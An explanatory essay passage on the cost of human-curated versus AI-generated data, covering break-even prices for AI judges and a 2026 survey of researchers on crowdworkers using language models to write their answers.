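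A comparison in *Absolute Zero* shows why the missing prices matter. A model trained on 57,000 human-curated problems scored 1.8 points higher than one trained by self-play from the same starting model. That many problems would cost $28,500 at SNLI's price of 50 cents each, or $11.4 million at the $200 each of Humanity's Last Exam. The lower total might be reasonable for such a small gain, depending on the cost of computing, but the higher one would be hard to defend.

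The break-even price is easier to calculate for AI judges. In the earlier example of correcting AI labels with human ones, 500 human labels and 10,000 AI labels gave about the same precision as 1,000 human labels alone. The 10,000 AI labels replaced 500 human ones, so they were worth buying if each cost less than a twentieth of the price of a human label. When the AI disagreed with people twice as often, its labels were not worth buying at any price.

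### When crowdworkers use language models

All these calculations assume the human data really comes from people. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests less experienced researchers may have missed some cases.

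Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. Mint reports up to 46% for Mechanical Turk, apparently from the same study. In later research, 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions.

Nearly all of the 44 researchers had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions. Most of the 31 gave a warning or added questions to check that workers were paying attention, and about a third disabled copying and pasting. Workers can get around all these measures, and a warning may give some of them the idea.

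Detection is no more reliable. The researchers mostly looked for a style that seemed typical of AI or for suspiciously fast work, and only five used detection software. After finding machine-written answers, 25 of the 44 excluded them, but six kept them without any special treatment.

The sample probably overstates concern, because researchers who had encountered the problem had more reason to respond. The responses also illustrate the problem, since nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

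Of the 120 respondents who gave an opinion, only 14 considered language models unacceptable in any crowdsourced study, while 61 would allow them for some purposes, such as correcting grammar. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing can survive if researchers stop treating it as a quick way to get data. They recommend adequate pay, short and meaningful tasks, and supervised settings when a study depends on authentic human answers, though most of these measures make each answer more expensive.

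Undetected machine text raises the real price of human answers. If answers cost a dollar each and a model wrote 34% of them, each human answer costs $1.52. A filter that removed 70% of the machine answers and 10% of the human ones would leave 594 human and 102 machine answers out of every 1,000. That would reduce the machine share to 15% but raise the price of a human answer to $1.68.

The damage can be greater than the lost money. Respondents to the survey worried that answers would become more alike and reflect fewer points of view, and buying more of them would not restore the missing variety. Machine answers also make human labels less useful for correcting an AI judge. In the earlier example, correcting for an 8-point gap between the AI's choices and people's lowered an estimate from 62% to 54%. If a model that made the same choices as the judge had supplied 34% of the "human" labels,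 the gap would have appeared to be 5.3 points, and the corrected estimate would have been 56.7%.

Adversarial collection is less vulnerable to writers who use a language model, because a confirmed error is still an error when a model wrote the sentence. The attacks will probably be less varied, though. Checkers who use a language model could do more harm. If their model makes the same mistakes as the model in the loop, they will reject valid attacks, and the verified error rate will fall even though the model in the loop has not improved.
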